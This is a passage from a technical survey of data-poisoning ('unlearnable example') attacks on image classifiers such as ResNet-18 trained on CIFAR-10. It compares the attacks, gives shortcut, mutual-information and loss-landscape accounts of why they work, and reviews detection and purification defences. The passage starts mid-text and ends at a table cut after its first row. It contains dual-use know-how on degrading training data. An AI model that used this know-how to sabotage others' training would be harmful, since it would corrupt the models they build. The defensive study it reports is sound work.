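The asterisk means sliding the filter over the image. The filter's central weight is 1, and the others are small random numbers that the poisoner derives from a secret key. Dogs and cats are then blurred slightly differently, and a network can learn to recognise the blur instead of the animal. The difference between $x'$ and $x$ depends on the picture and is large near edges, so a trainer cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed pattern. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CUDA lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 81% to 9%.

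In their original papers, LSP, AR and OPS each reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20%, so the poisoner loses little by working without a surrogate if the trainer takes no precautions. The poisoner also doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the trainer's model. But all four methods need a class label for every image, so the poisoner still has to guess the trainer's classes.

### The attacks side by side

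The budgets in the table are those for CIFAR-10, where the original papers give one.

| Attack | What the poisoner optimises | Norm | Budget | Surrogate | Labels needed | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Low loss on perturbed images | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | Trained together with the noise | For every image | Faint noise |
| TAP | High loss, or low loss on a wrong class | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | Fixed, trained on clean data | For every image | Faint noise, less at 4/255 |
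| HYPO | Low loss on the correct class | $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 or 8/255 | Fixed, trained on clean data | For every image | Faint noise |
| DeepConfuse | High clean loss after a simulated training step | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.032 | Retrained in each of 500 rounds | To train the generator | Artefacts in large images |
| NTGA | High held-out loss according to a formula | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | Infinitely wide networks, never trained | For every image | Smooth or fine-grained, depending on $t$ |
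| GUE | High clean loss once the classifier has responded | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | Trained together with the generator | To train the generator | Faint noise |
| VTG | Low loss, and noise that matches the label | $\ell_\infty$ | Chosen by the poisoner | Trained together with the generator | To train the generator | Depends on the budget |
| LSP | Nothing; random separable blocks | $\ell_2$ | 1.30 | None | For every image | Faint coloured squares |
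| AR | Nothing; a fixed recurrence | $\ell_2$ | 1.00 | None | For every image | Faint texture |
| OPS | A large and consistent change to one pixel | $\ell_0$ (number of pixels changed) | 1 pixel | None | For every image | One odd pixel, visible up close |
| CUDA | Nothing; random blur filters | None | Set by the strength of the blur | None | For every image | Visible blurring |

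## Why a model trained on poisoned images fails, and what it still learns

EM, TAP and random class-wise noise are quite different methods, but each can leave a network with roughly chance accuracy. The usual explanation is that each gives the network a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is absent from clean test images. Shortcuts also occur naturally. Some classifiers fail to recognise a cow without grass behind it, because the cows in their training pictures usually stood on grass. A poisoner adds a shortcut on purpose and makes it faint enough for people to miss.

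### Evidence for the shortcut

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how linearly separable the perturbations from several attacks are, and the results led them to design LSP. They trained a linear model to predict each image's class from its perturbation alone. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from DeepConfuse, NTGA, EM and targeted TAP, and 91.5% of those from untargeted TAP. A linear model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images fitted only 49.9%. These are all training accuracies, so they show how easy the patterns are to fit.

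Yu and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced ReLU, the common activation function used in the surrogates, with a smooth one. ReLU makes a network piecewise linear, which might otherwise have explained the results.

They also tested LSP, which reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.5%, and concluded that linear separability is sufficient for an attack to work. Their own ablation suggests that this is a bit too strong, because the shortcut must also survive any changes the trainer makes to the images. When they drew a separate random value for every pixel instead of filling blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, networks trained with ordinary random crops and flips kept high test accuracy.

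Poisoning a single class shows the mechanism more directly. When EM noise was added to one CIFAR-10 class, the network correctly classified 2.4% of test images from that class and 94.6% of those from the others. Without the noise pattern, nearly all test images from the poisoned class are assigned to other classes.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, showed how heavily networks depend on the added pattern. They shifted every colour value up or down by half its full range, which destroys much of the picture. Accuracy on held-out poisoned images stayed above 90% for all five poisons tested, including EM, NTGA and AR. On clean images, accuracy was between 10% and 15%.

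### A two-feature example

A calculation shows how a shortcut can ruin a classifier that still uses the real feature. Suppose the class $y$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and each image consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. The first, $x_1$, is a real feature with mean $0.5y$ and variance 1. The second, $x_2$, has mean 0 and variance 0.25 in both classes, so it is useless for classification.

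The poisoner adds $1.74y$ to $x_2$. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every colour value has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, and here the whole perturbation is along $x_2$.

The best linear rule weights each feature by its mean in the positive class divided by its variance, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. On the poisoned data the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.5, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1.74}{0.25} = 6.96$$

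The weighted sum has the same standard deviation on poisoned and clean data, because the poison changes only the mean:

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times 1 + 6.96^2 \times 0.25} = \sqrt{0.25 + 12.11} \approx 3.516$$

On poisoned data, its mean for the positive class is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 6.96 \times 1.74 \approx 12.36$. The training accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{12.36}{3.516}\right) = \Phi(3.516) \approx 99.98\%$$

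On clean data $x_2$ has mean 0 again, so only the first term of the mean is left:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{3.516}\right) = \Phi(0.071) \approx 52.8\%$$

A rule trained on clean data would have weights 0.5 and 0, and its accuracy would be $\Phi(0.25/0.5) = \Phi(0.5) \approx 69.1\%$.

Both rules give the real feature the same weight. The poisoned rule fails because it multiplies the random variation in $x_2$ by 6.96, enough to outweigh $x_1$. Setting $w_2$ to zero would restore accuracy to 69.1%.

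Halving the perturbation raises clean accuracy only to about 55.5%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% in this example, however large the perturbation. To lower it further, the poison has to push a real feature towards the wrong class, as TAP does.

### Shortcuts that are not linear

Yu and colleagues' evidence left open whether a shortcut has to be linear. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the test with newer attacks and found a counterexample in AR. A linear model fitted the perturbations of almost every other attack perfectly or nearly perfectly, but it reached only 39.58% accuracy on AR's, lower than the 53.88% it reached on clean images. AR still reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 14%.

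A convolutional network with only two layers can still separate AR perturbations, because small filters detect them easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest describing effective perturbations as simple rather than linearly separable. Under this description, whether a perturbation is simple depends on the network architecture the trainer uses.

Results in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) support this. The table gives the test accuracy of five networks trained on CIFAR-10.

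| Network | Clean | EM | TAP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers | 56% | 33% | 56% | 57% |
| Three fully connected layers | 62% | 29% | 61% | 62% |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 81% | 26% | 31% | 73% |
| ResNet-18 | 94% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 91% | 27% | 24% | 24% |

A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it cannot easily apply one small filter everywhere, and AR does not harm it. The vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and processes each with the same weights, which may be why AR works on it even though it is not a convolutional network.

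TAP is harder to explain. A linear model can separate its perturbations, yet it also does not damage the fully connected networks. But the networks train on whole poisoned images, never on the perturbations alone. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted linear models to whole poisoned images, the models reached 100% accuracy for EM, 62% for TAP and 54% for AR, which is no better than for clean images. This matches the table, where only EM damages the fully connected networks.

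For random class-wise noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao proved that the poisoned images themselves become linearly separable if they are large enough. With $N$ images, $C$ classes and $d$ colour values per image, each shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, the probability is at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this guarantee is uninformative because $NC$ is 500,000 and the first exponential is about 0.85, which makes the bound far below zero. Even so, a linear rule that used the ten perturbations as its weights classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly. The bound becomes useful for larger images. For 100 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels and 16/255, it limits the chance of failure to less than one in a million.

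*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* moved perturbations onto randomly chosen other images to test whether a network would predict the class each perturbation came from. A ResNet-18 trained on AR predicted that class 99.5% of the time, and one trained on NTGA about 88% of the time. The figure was only 18% for REM, a version of EM designed to survive adversarial training, even though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could separate REM's perturbations perfectly with a linear model. Linear separability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to follow a perturbation. REM's shortcut seems to depend on how the perturbation combines with its own image.

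### What the network has learned anyway

In the two-feature example, the real feature was available from the start. A network has to learn its features from pixels, and it might never learn the real one if a shortcut has already reduced the training loss.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of a poisoned network. The layers before it form a *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers (512 for a ResNet-18), and the last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. The team trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 60 passes, saving it after each one. They then froze each saved feature extractor and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. If the resulting network has high accuracy, the feature extractor must have learned something useful about clean images.

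The table shows the best test accuracy over all saved versions.

| Training data for the feature extractor | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| TAP | 69.99% |
| Random class-wise noise | 66.79% |
| AR | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 57.12% |
| OPS | 47.70% |
| LSP | 43.31% |
| REM | 41.02% |
| EM, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| EM, class-wise | 34.09% |

TAP left the original network with 8% accuracy, but the network's features could support 70%, and they kept improving throughout training. This makes sense because TAP adds features of real objects with the wrong labels. The 8% accuracy was also a hint that the network had learned something, since a network that had learned nothing would get about 10%.

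With AR and random class-wise noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes and then got worse. EM suppressed useful features the most. Its class-wise version left features slightly worse than random ones, and the small advantage of the sample-wise version's features may come from picking the best of 60 saved networks by test accuracy.

The result for TAP also holds on other networks and another dataset. Its features gave 65% to 72% on three other architectures and 87% on SVHN, where random features gave 32%. AR's result depends much more on the network. Its features gave 61% with a vision transformer but only 37% with VGG-16, where random features gave 36%.

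The 5,000 clean images account for part of the accuracy. The random-weights baseline, which uses the same images with an untrained feature extractor, reaches 36%. The remaining 34 percentage points for TAP must come from training on poisoned data.

But a trainer with 5,000 clean, labelled images can do better by training a new network on them. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.6%. Adding the other 45,000 images raised this only to 85.3% when they carried adversarial poison, and to 85.2% when they carried EM poison. Retraining the last layer is therefore a poor way to recover accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it's useful for examining a poisoned network.

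How much this matters for privacy depends on what the owner was promised. TAP leaves an unsuspecting trainer with a bad classifier, but it does not meet a promise that nobody can learn anything from the images. Low test accuracy cannot show that such a promise has been met, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues want new attacks to undergo this kind of audit.

The distinction matters most for the selfies that Huang and colleagues had in mind. Face recognition systems often discard the last layer and compare the features of two photos directly, so a poison that mainly corrupts the last layer might offer little protection. However, features that help tell cats from trucks reflect general knowledge about pictures, and the experiment does not show that anyone could recover a particular image or identify a person.

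### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues object that shortcuts do not explain why some poisons do more damage than others, or why deep networks suffer more than shallow ones. Their alternative uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For the features $Z$ of a clean image and the features $Z'$ of its poisoned version, it is

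$$I(Z, Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

where $p(z,z')$ is the joint probability density and $p(z)$ and $p(z')$ are the separate ones. It is zero if the two are independent. The proposal is that a poison works by making the network represent clean and poisoned images so differently that what it learns about one no longer applies to the other.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so they projected the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions and averaged the estimates. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 for random noise without a class pattern, 0.64 for EM and 0.56 for AR. Three other estimators showed the same trend.

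Across ten kinds of perturbation, the fall in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the fall in accuracy. The correlation for linear separability was only 0.03 when separability was measured on the perturbations and 0.28 when it was measured on the poisoned images.

The comparison is a little uneven because the 0.78 correlation includes harmless random noise, which the separability figures leave out. Removing the noise lowers it to 0.70. Also removing MI-UE, an attack that Zhu, Miao and colleagues built to reduce mutual information, lowers it to 0.57 and leaves eight attacks, some of which differ in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Mutual information still does better than linear separability, whose correlation stays near zero, but this is weak evidence for a general law.

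An intervention gives somewhat stronger support. Adding a penalty on mutual information to EM lowered the estimate from 0.64 to 0.53 and the ResNet-18's accuracy from 24% to 16%.

The shortcut account does not predict that poisoning harms deep networks much more than linear classifiers. A linear classifier reached 32% accuracy when trained on EM, compared with 39% when trained on clean data, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94% to 24%. If the shortcut is linear, the linear classifier should have relied on it completely. A linear classifier works directly on the pixels, and the budget limits how far the poisoned pixels can differ from the clean ones, but a deep network can amplify a small difference from layer to layer until the poisoned and clean features have little in common.

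However, a simpler reason may be that these networks were trained with random crops and flips, which move the perturbation around. Zhu, Yu and Gao had noted that such changes easily destroy linear separability. A convolutional network can recognise a pattern that has moved, whereas a linear classifier with fixed weights for each pixel mostly can't. Adding more depth also had little effect, since going from 18 layers to 152 lowered accuracy on EM by less than one percentage point.

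*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* proposes almost the opposite, that poison makes deep networks behave more like linear ones. Its evidence is that networks trained on half-poisoned data lost more accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack at test time than networks trained only on clean images. With a step of 1/255, the gap was 10 to 25 percentage points, depending on the poison. But vulnerability to such an attack is a loose measure of linearity. And if poisoned networks simply became linear classifiers, they should keep at least 30% accuracy, as real linear classifiers do.

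The theory behind the mutual-information account is also weaker than it looks. Under assumptions that include normally distributed features, Zhu, Miao and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{poisoned}} - 4I(Z,Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(Z,Z')$$

$R$ is the expected error, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $d$ measures how differently the clean and poisoned features are distributed. Lower mutual information raises the upper limit on clean error, but the error can still be below that limit. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2. If $R$ is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, the limit has no effect unless the mutual information is above 2.

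Mutual information also does not reliably indicate how much a trainer could recover. Among the existing attacks, EM reduced mutual information least and AR reduced it most, yet in the last-layer experiment the features learned from EM-poisoned data were much less useful than those learned from AR-poisoned data.

### The loss-landscape account

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, look at the training process instead of the finished network. Imagine the training loss as a landscape, with the network's parameters as the position and the loss as the height. Training moves downhill, so if the ground is flat, each step changes very little. They measure this for one layer at a time, with the other layers frozen:

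$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l, \epsilon, t) = \max_{\|v\|_p \le \epsilon} \big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l + v) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_l)\big|$$

SAL stands for sharpness-aware learnability. $\theta_l$ contains the parameters of layer $l$ after $t$ passes through the data, $v$ is a small change to them, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the training set. A layer with high SAL still affects the loss, and it counts as learnable if its SAL is above a cut-off taken from a network trained on clean data.

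During training on clean CIFAR-10, an average of 3.32 parameter groups in a ResNet-18 counted as learnable. The average fell to 0.62 with EM and 0.52 with OPS, but rose to 5.44 with TAP. Ye and colleagues conclude that EM and OPS stop most of the network from learning, while TAP lets it continue to learn the wrong things. They therefore do not regard TAP as truly unlearnable. Their score for comparing poisons, Unlearnable Distance, is based on the same count.

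This differs from the shortcut account, which treats EM and TAP alike. It agrees with the last-layer experiment, where TAP left the best features and EM the worst. The agreement doesn't extend much further, since OPS had fewer learnable parameters than EM but left better features.

Ye and colleagues poisoned images from Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for several vision tasks, and found that the poison barely affected tasks such as segmentation. Shortcuts can explain part of this, since a pattern that reveals an image's class doesn't help a network outline the objects in it. But when one network learned several tasks together, the poison failed even on scene classification, where a shortcut should have worked. Ye and colleagues think the tasks pull the shared parameters in different directions, which keeps the parameters from settling into a flat region.

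Results on larger images weaken this explanation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, LSP left a ResNet-18 with 4.4% accuracy, but the count of learnable parameters rose from 1.86 to 3.34. DeepConfuse, REM and OPS also raised the count, and only EM, of the six poisons tested, lowered it. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, even EM raised it. A poison can evidently work without flattening the landscape. Where the landscape does become flat, the shortcut may be the cause, because once it has reduced the training loss, changing the network's other layers can reduce the loss little further.

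## Cleaning the images before training

A trainer who has scraped a set of images can't directly see whether someone poisoned it. Setting some images aside for validation doesn't help, because they carry the same shortcut as the rest. Without test images from another source, the trainer would think that training had gone very well.

### Detecting a poisoned set

Zhu, Yu and Gao use this ease of fitting to detect poisoning. Their first test trains a very simple network on the whole set and flags the set as poisoned if training accuracy is above 70%. A linear model reaches a training accuracy of only 46.5% on clean CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on clean CIFAR-100, but nearly 100% on a set poisoned with EM. A two-layer network also works, but a three-layer network does not, because it fits clean images well too.

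Their second test uses the brightness shift that poison survives. The trainer subtracts half the colour range from every pixel value, trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, and flags the set if accuracy on unshifted held-out images is above 70%.

The table gives the accuracy in each test for CIFAR-10, with the whole set poisoned.

| Training set | Linear model | Two-layer network | Brightness shift |
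|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| EM, sample-wise | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Error-maximising noise | 80.5% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| OPS | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| AR | 47.0% | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| CP | 47.5% | 56.9% | 81.3% |
| CUDA | 97.9% | 80.4% | 13.6% |

No single test catches every poison in the table. The linear model misses AR, and both simple networks miss CP, a poison aimed at networks that learn from images without labels. The brightness shift catches AR and CP but misses CUDA. A trainer who runs both the linear test and the brightness test, and distrusts the set if either gives a high score, would catch every poison in the table.

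The tests work less well on sets that are only partly poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao ran the brightness test with five poisons at several poisoning rates. It flagged all five when 60% of the images were poisoned, but only two at 40% and one at 20%. The test also gives one result for the whole set, so a trainer whose set is flagged still doesn't know which images to remove.

The 70% threshold may not carry over to other data either, since it is based on three clean datasets that are all fairly hard for a linear model. On MNIST, a linear model reaches about 92% accuracy without poison, so the test would wrongly flag the clean data as poisoned.

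Data augmentation, the random changes that trainers make to images during training, can also stop the simple networks from revealing poison. With strong random crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion, the two-layer network fitted 27% of both clean and EM-poisoned CIFAR-10. The trainer can easily avoid this by leaving out augmentation when testing for poison.

Given these gaps, a cautious trainer might clean every scraped set without testing it first. The accuracy lost by cleaning unpoisoned images then matters as much as the accuracy recovered by cleaning poisoned ones.

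### Greyscale, fewer colour levels and JPEG

Compression is the image-cleaning method that takes the least compute. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) used greyscale conversion, reduced bit depth and JPEG compression against 12 attacks, and restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 82% on average. The three techniques remove different kinds of perturbation.

**Greyscale** replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one weighted sum, usually

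$$0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

Converting an image to greyscale removes patterns of colour but leaves patterns of brightness, because it replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted sum. If a perturbation raises red by 8 steps and lowers green by 4, the sum changes by 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 ≈ 0.04, so the perturbation almost vanishes. If it raises all three colours by 8, the sum also rises by 8 and the perturbation remains.

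The kind of pattern a poison contains depends largely on the surrogate. Liu, Zhao and Larson found that barely trained surrogates, such as EM's, produce patterns that vary slowly across the image, and converting the images to greyscale works very well against them. Fully trained surrogates, such as TAP's, produce fine-grained patterns that do not depend on colour, and a network trained on greyscale TAP images does about as badly as one trained on the colour versions. Greyscale also does little against AR, because its fine texture remains in the image's brightness.

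**Reduced bit depth** rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With two bits, the levels are 0, 85, 170 and 255. Rounding usually removes a change of 8 steps, but in about one value in eleven the change crosses a halfway point between levels, and the rounded value jumps by 85. Averaged over many pixels, the change is still about 8. The poison therefore remains in a noisier form, and a network that combines evidence from the whole image may still detect it. This may be why reduced bit depth was rarely the best of the three.

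**JPEG** separates brightness from colour and divides each into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. At quality 10, on a scale that goes to 100, the usual step sizes for brightness are between 50 and 80 for the smoothest patterns and 255 for the finest.

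A perturbation that changes all 64 brightness values in a block by 8 has an $\ell_2$ norm of 8 × √64 = 64. If it consists entirely of one of the finest patterns, that pattern's strength changes by 64. This is less than half the rounding step of 255, so the change rounds to zero unless the picture has strong detail of its own in that pattern. In one of the smoothest patterns, a change of 64 is more than half a step and often survives. JPEG is therefore the right choice against TAP and AR, where greyscale fails. It also works against many smooth poisons, partly because it stores colour less precisely than brightness.

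Cleaning the images substantially lowers test accuracy even when the training set isn't poisoned. Compressing clean CIFAR-10 at quality 10 lowers a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.68% to 85.38%, and reducing the bit depth lowers it to 88.65%. When Zhu, Yu and Gao reran image shortcut squeezing, it gave between 83.8% and 85.6% on EM, error-maximising noise, NTGA, AR and REM. These figures are close to 85.38%, so the compression probably removed nearly all of the poison, and most of the remaining gap to clean training probably came from the compression itself.

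They got only 67% on Region-16, a class-wise poison made of 16 flat blocks. Each block is 8 by 8 pixels, the same size as a JPEG block, so the perturbation changes only the block's average colour, which JPEG preserves best.

A poisoner who expects greyscale can prepare for it, most simply by including the conversion $g$ when computing the noise. EM, for example, would then lower the surrogate's loss on $g(x+\delta)$ instead of $x+\delta$. Noise that exists only in the colours does not lower this loss, so the optimisation has to put the shortcut into the brightness. Liu, Zhao and Larson tested poisons adapted to their compressions and concluded that adaptation does not satisfactorily counter those compressions. The trainer also acts after the poison is made, and can respond to one that survives greyscale by trying JPEG.

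This advantage is also a reason to read compression results with care. A trainer who picks the best compression for each poison must either know the attack or have clean test images for comparing the options. A trainer can apply JPEG at quality 10 to every set without knowing the attack, but this limits accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 85%.

### Subtracting what a linear model finds

Compression doesn't look for the shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues find it first and then remove it, in a method they call orthogonal projection:

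1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 passes. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with 3,072 rows, one for each colour value, and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Compute the QR decomposition $W = QR$. The columns of $Q$ cover the same directions as those of $W$, but they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.
3. Replace every image $x$ with $x_r = x - QQ^{\top}x$.
4. Train the real network on the new images.

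In step 3, $Q^{\top}x$ gives the image's component along each of the ten directions, and multiplying by $Q$ turns those ten numbers back into an image. Subtracting that image from $x$ removes everything along the directions the linear classifier used.

The two-feature example shows why this can work. The poisoned linear rule there had weights 0.5 for the real feature $x_1$ and 6.96 for the useless feature $x_2$. With only one column of weights, projection removes that single direction and leaves the perpendicular one, which is proportional to $6.96x_1 - 0.5x_2$. A classifier trained on what is left predicts the sign of this expression. On clean data its accuracy is

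$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{6.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{6.96^2 \times 1 + 0.5^2 \times 0.25}}\right) = \Phi(0.4997) \approx 69.1\%$$

compared with 52.8% before and 69.1% for a rule trained on clean data. Projection has removed almost exactly the poisoned feature.

In the same example, the linear rule learned from clean data uses only $x_1$, so projection would remove the one useful feature and leave accuracy at 50%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and loses only ten, so the damage is much smaller. On clean CIFAR-10, projection lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.2%. Projection removes more from CIFAR-100 images, which lose 100 directions for the 100 classes, though larger images have far more dimensions to begin with.

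| Poison on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random class-wise noise | 10.0% | 90.4% |
| EM, class-wise | 14.5% | 90.0% |
| LSP | 25.8% | 88.0% |
| OPS | 15.4% | 87.9% |
| NTGA | 40.8% | 82.2% |
| EM, sample-wise | 24.6% | 65.2% |
| OPS and EM combined | 20.1% | 39.4% |
| REM | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| TAP | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| AR | 13.8% | 13.0% |

Projection makes class-wise noise almost harmless. It also works well against OPS, where the linear model's weights identify the altered pixel. OPS changes one pixel by far more than 8/255, so projection is a better choice against it than a method that assumes small perturbations.

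Projection fails completely against AR, because AR's perturbations are not linearly separable. The linear classifier learns what it can from the images themselves, and projection removes those features instead of the poison. The perturbations of TAP and REM are linearly separable on their own, but a linear model has more trouble finding them in whole images. Training the linear model for longer often made the results worse, perhaps because it started to memorise individual images.

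### Trying many transformations

Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome the limits of linear projection by using nonlinear transformations. Some of these shrink or expand the bright areas of an image. Others blur it, turn it into pure black and white, or copy one colour channel over the other two. The trainer adds a transformed copy of the whole training set to the original, trains a model and checks its accuracy on clean test images. If accuracy has improved, the trainer keeps the copy and tries the next transformation, until the set is up to six times its original size.

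The reported improvements over orthogonal projection range from 0.65% to 234.74% for 11 of 13 attacks, and exceed 100% for AR and REM. These improvements are relative, so if projection leaves a network with 13% accuracy on AR, as in the table above, a 100% improvement brings it to 26%, which is still far from recovery.

The method is not attack-agnostic either, because Hapuarachchi and colleagues choose the transformations and their settings separately for each poisoned set. They say that the trainer uses the clean test images only for evaluation, but the algorithm uses accuracy on those images to decide whether to keep each transformation. Their CIFAR-10 models also start from weights learned on ImageNet, so part of their accuracy comes from clean images. A trainer with only the scraped images would probably see smaller gains.

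### Undoing a class-wise blur

CUDA needs a different treatment because it blurs each class with its own filter instead of adding a small pattern. The average change it makes to a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of 6.63, more than four times that of EM. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) combines two standard image operations to counter it.

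The first is sharpening, which exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its neighbours. Their filter is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.375 & 0 \\ -0.375 & 2.5 & -0.375 \\ 0 & -0.375 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights add up to 1, so flat areas stay unchanged and edges become stronger. If every image got the same filter, dog and cat images would still differ in how blurred they were. Kim and Sandoval-Segura therefore draw slightly different weights at random for every image, so images of one class no longer share exactly the same blur.

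The second operation uses the same wave patterns as JPEG, but applies them to the whole image at once. The trainer computes the strength of every pattern, removes the finer ones and turns the rest back into an image. On CIFAR-10, the best setting kept the lowest 30% of frequencies in each direction, or about 10 by 10 patterns out of 32 by 32.

| Processing of CUDA-poisoned CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
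|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Fixed sharpening | 26.5% |
| Random sharpening | 29.0% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.5% |
| Fixed sharpening and filtering | 72.6% |
| Random sharpening and filtering | 78.5% |

The two operations together recover most of the lost accuracy, but neither recovers much alone. The randomness, which Kim and Sandoval-Segura present as the main idea, adds only six percentage points of accuracy over a fixed filter.

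A model trained on clean images reached 94.3%, so the gap is still large, and it is larger on other datasets. On CIFAR-100 the method raised accuracy from 17% to 53%, against 74% for clean training. On 100 ImageNet classes it raised accuracy from 3% to 43%, against 82%. The best filter for ImageNet kept only 11 by 11 patterns out of 224 by 224, about as much detail as a thumbnail 11 pixels wide. Such heavy filtering would degrade clean images too, so the cleaning itself probably causes some of the remaining gap. Kim and Sandoval-Segura also used a different cut-off for each dataset, and a trainer without clean test images would have to guess which one to use.

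### Purifiers that learn

The methods so far use fixed operations or a linear model. Other methods train a neural network to turn a poisoned image into a clean-looking one, which can remove the perturbation while losing less detail. The network has to learn what clean images look like, or what the poison looks like, and the methods differ most in where that information comes from.

**D-VAE** needs nothing except the poisoned set. It builds on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image $x$ into a short code $z$ and then reconstructs the image as $\hat x$. In its basic form, training minimises

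$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far the distribution of the code, $q(z\,|\,x)$, is from pure noise, and so limits how much information the code can carry. When this limit, the *rate*, is tight, the network mostly encodes the large shapes and colours and tends to drop the faint perturbation.

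It also drops fine detail that a classifier could use. D-VAE therefore adds a second branch that learns one vector for each class and uses it to reproduce the perturbation. The trainer can then subtract this estimated perturbation from the image and keep most of the detail. The first round removes the poison roughly, and a second refines the result.

**AVATAR** uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove random noise from pictures. The trainer first adds noise to the poisoned image $x'$,

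$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; z$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Too little noise leaves the poison in place, and too much destroys the picture.

The diffusion model does most of the cleaning. It is trained only on clean images and rebuilds each noisy image to resemble them. AVATAR's model was trained on all 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images. The added noise would not hide the poison by itself. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to every colour value, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74 is still almost six standard deviations long, so a network could still learn to detect it.

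**Learnable examples (LE)** also adds noise and removes it, but guides the removal so that the result stays close to the poisoned image in both its pixels and its overall appearance. The trainer fine-tunes a pretrained diffusion model on 10,000 clean images.

**BridgePure** (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) learns from pairs of clean and protected images. It assumes that the trainer can use the same protection tool as the owner and has a few clean images, such as older uploads, photos that someone else took at a party, or snapshots of paintings in a gallery. The trainer makes the pairs by running these images through the tool.

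BridgePure then trains a *diffusion bridge*. An ordinary diffusion model connects pictures with pure noise. A bridge connects two pictures, with the clean version $x_0$ at one end and the protected version $x_T$ at the other, and noisy intermediate images $x_t$ between them. The network $s_\theta$ learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\| s_\theta(x_t, x_T, t) - \nabla_{x_t} \log q(x_t \,|\, x_0, x_T)\big\|^2\Big]$$

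The gradient points towards more probable intermediate images, given both ends, and $\lambda(t)$ sets the weight of each stage. After training, the network starts from a protected image outside its training set and moves step by step towards the clean end, without needing $x_0$.

Wang and colleagues tested all four purifiers on the same poisoned data. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on the purified CIFAR-10 images. Training on the unpoisoned images gave 94.0%.

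| Purifier | Clean data used | EM | TAP | AR | OPS | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.8% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 13.7% | 21.0% |
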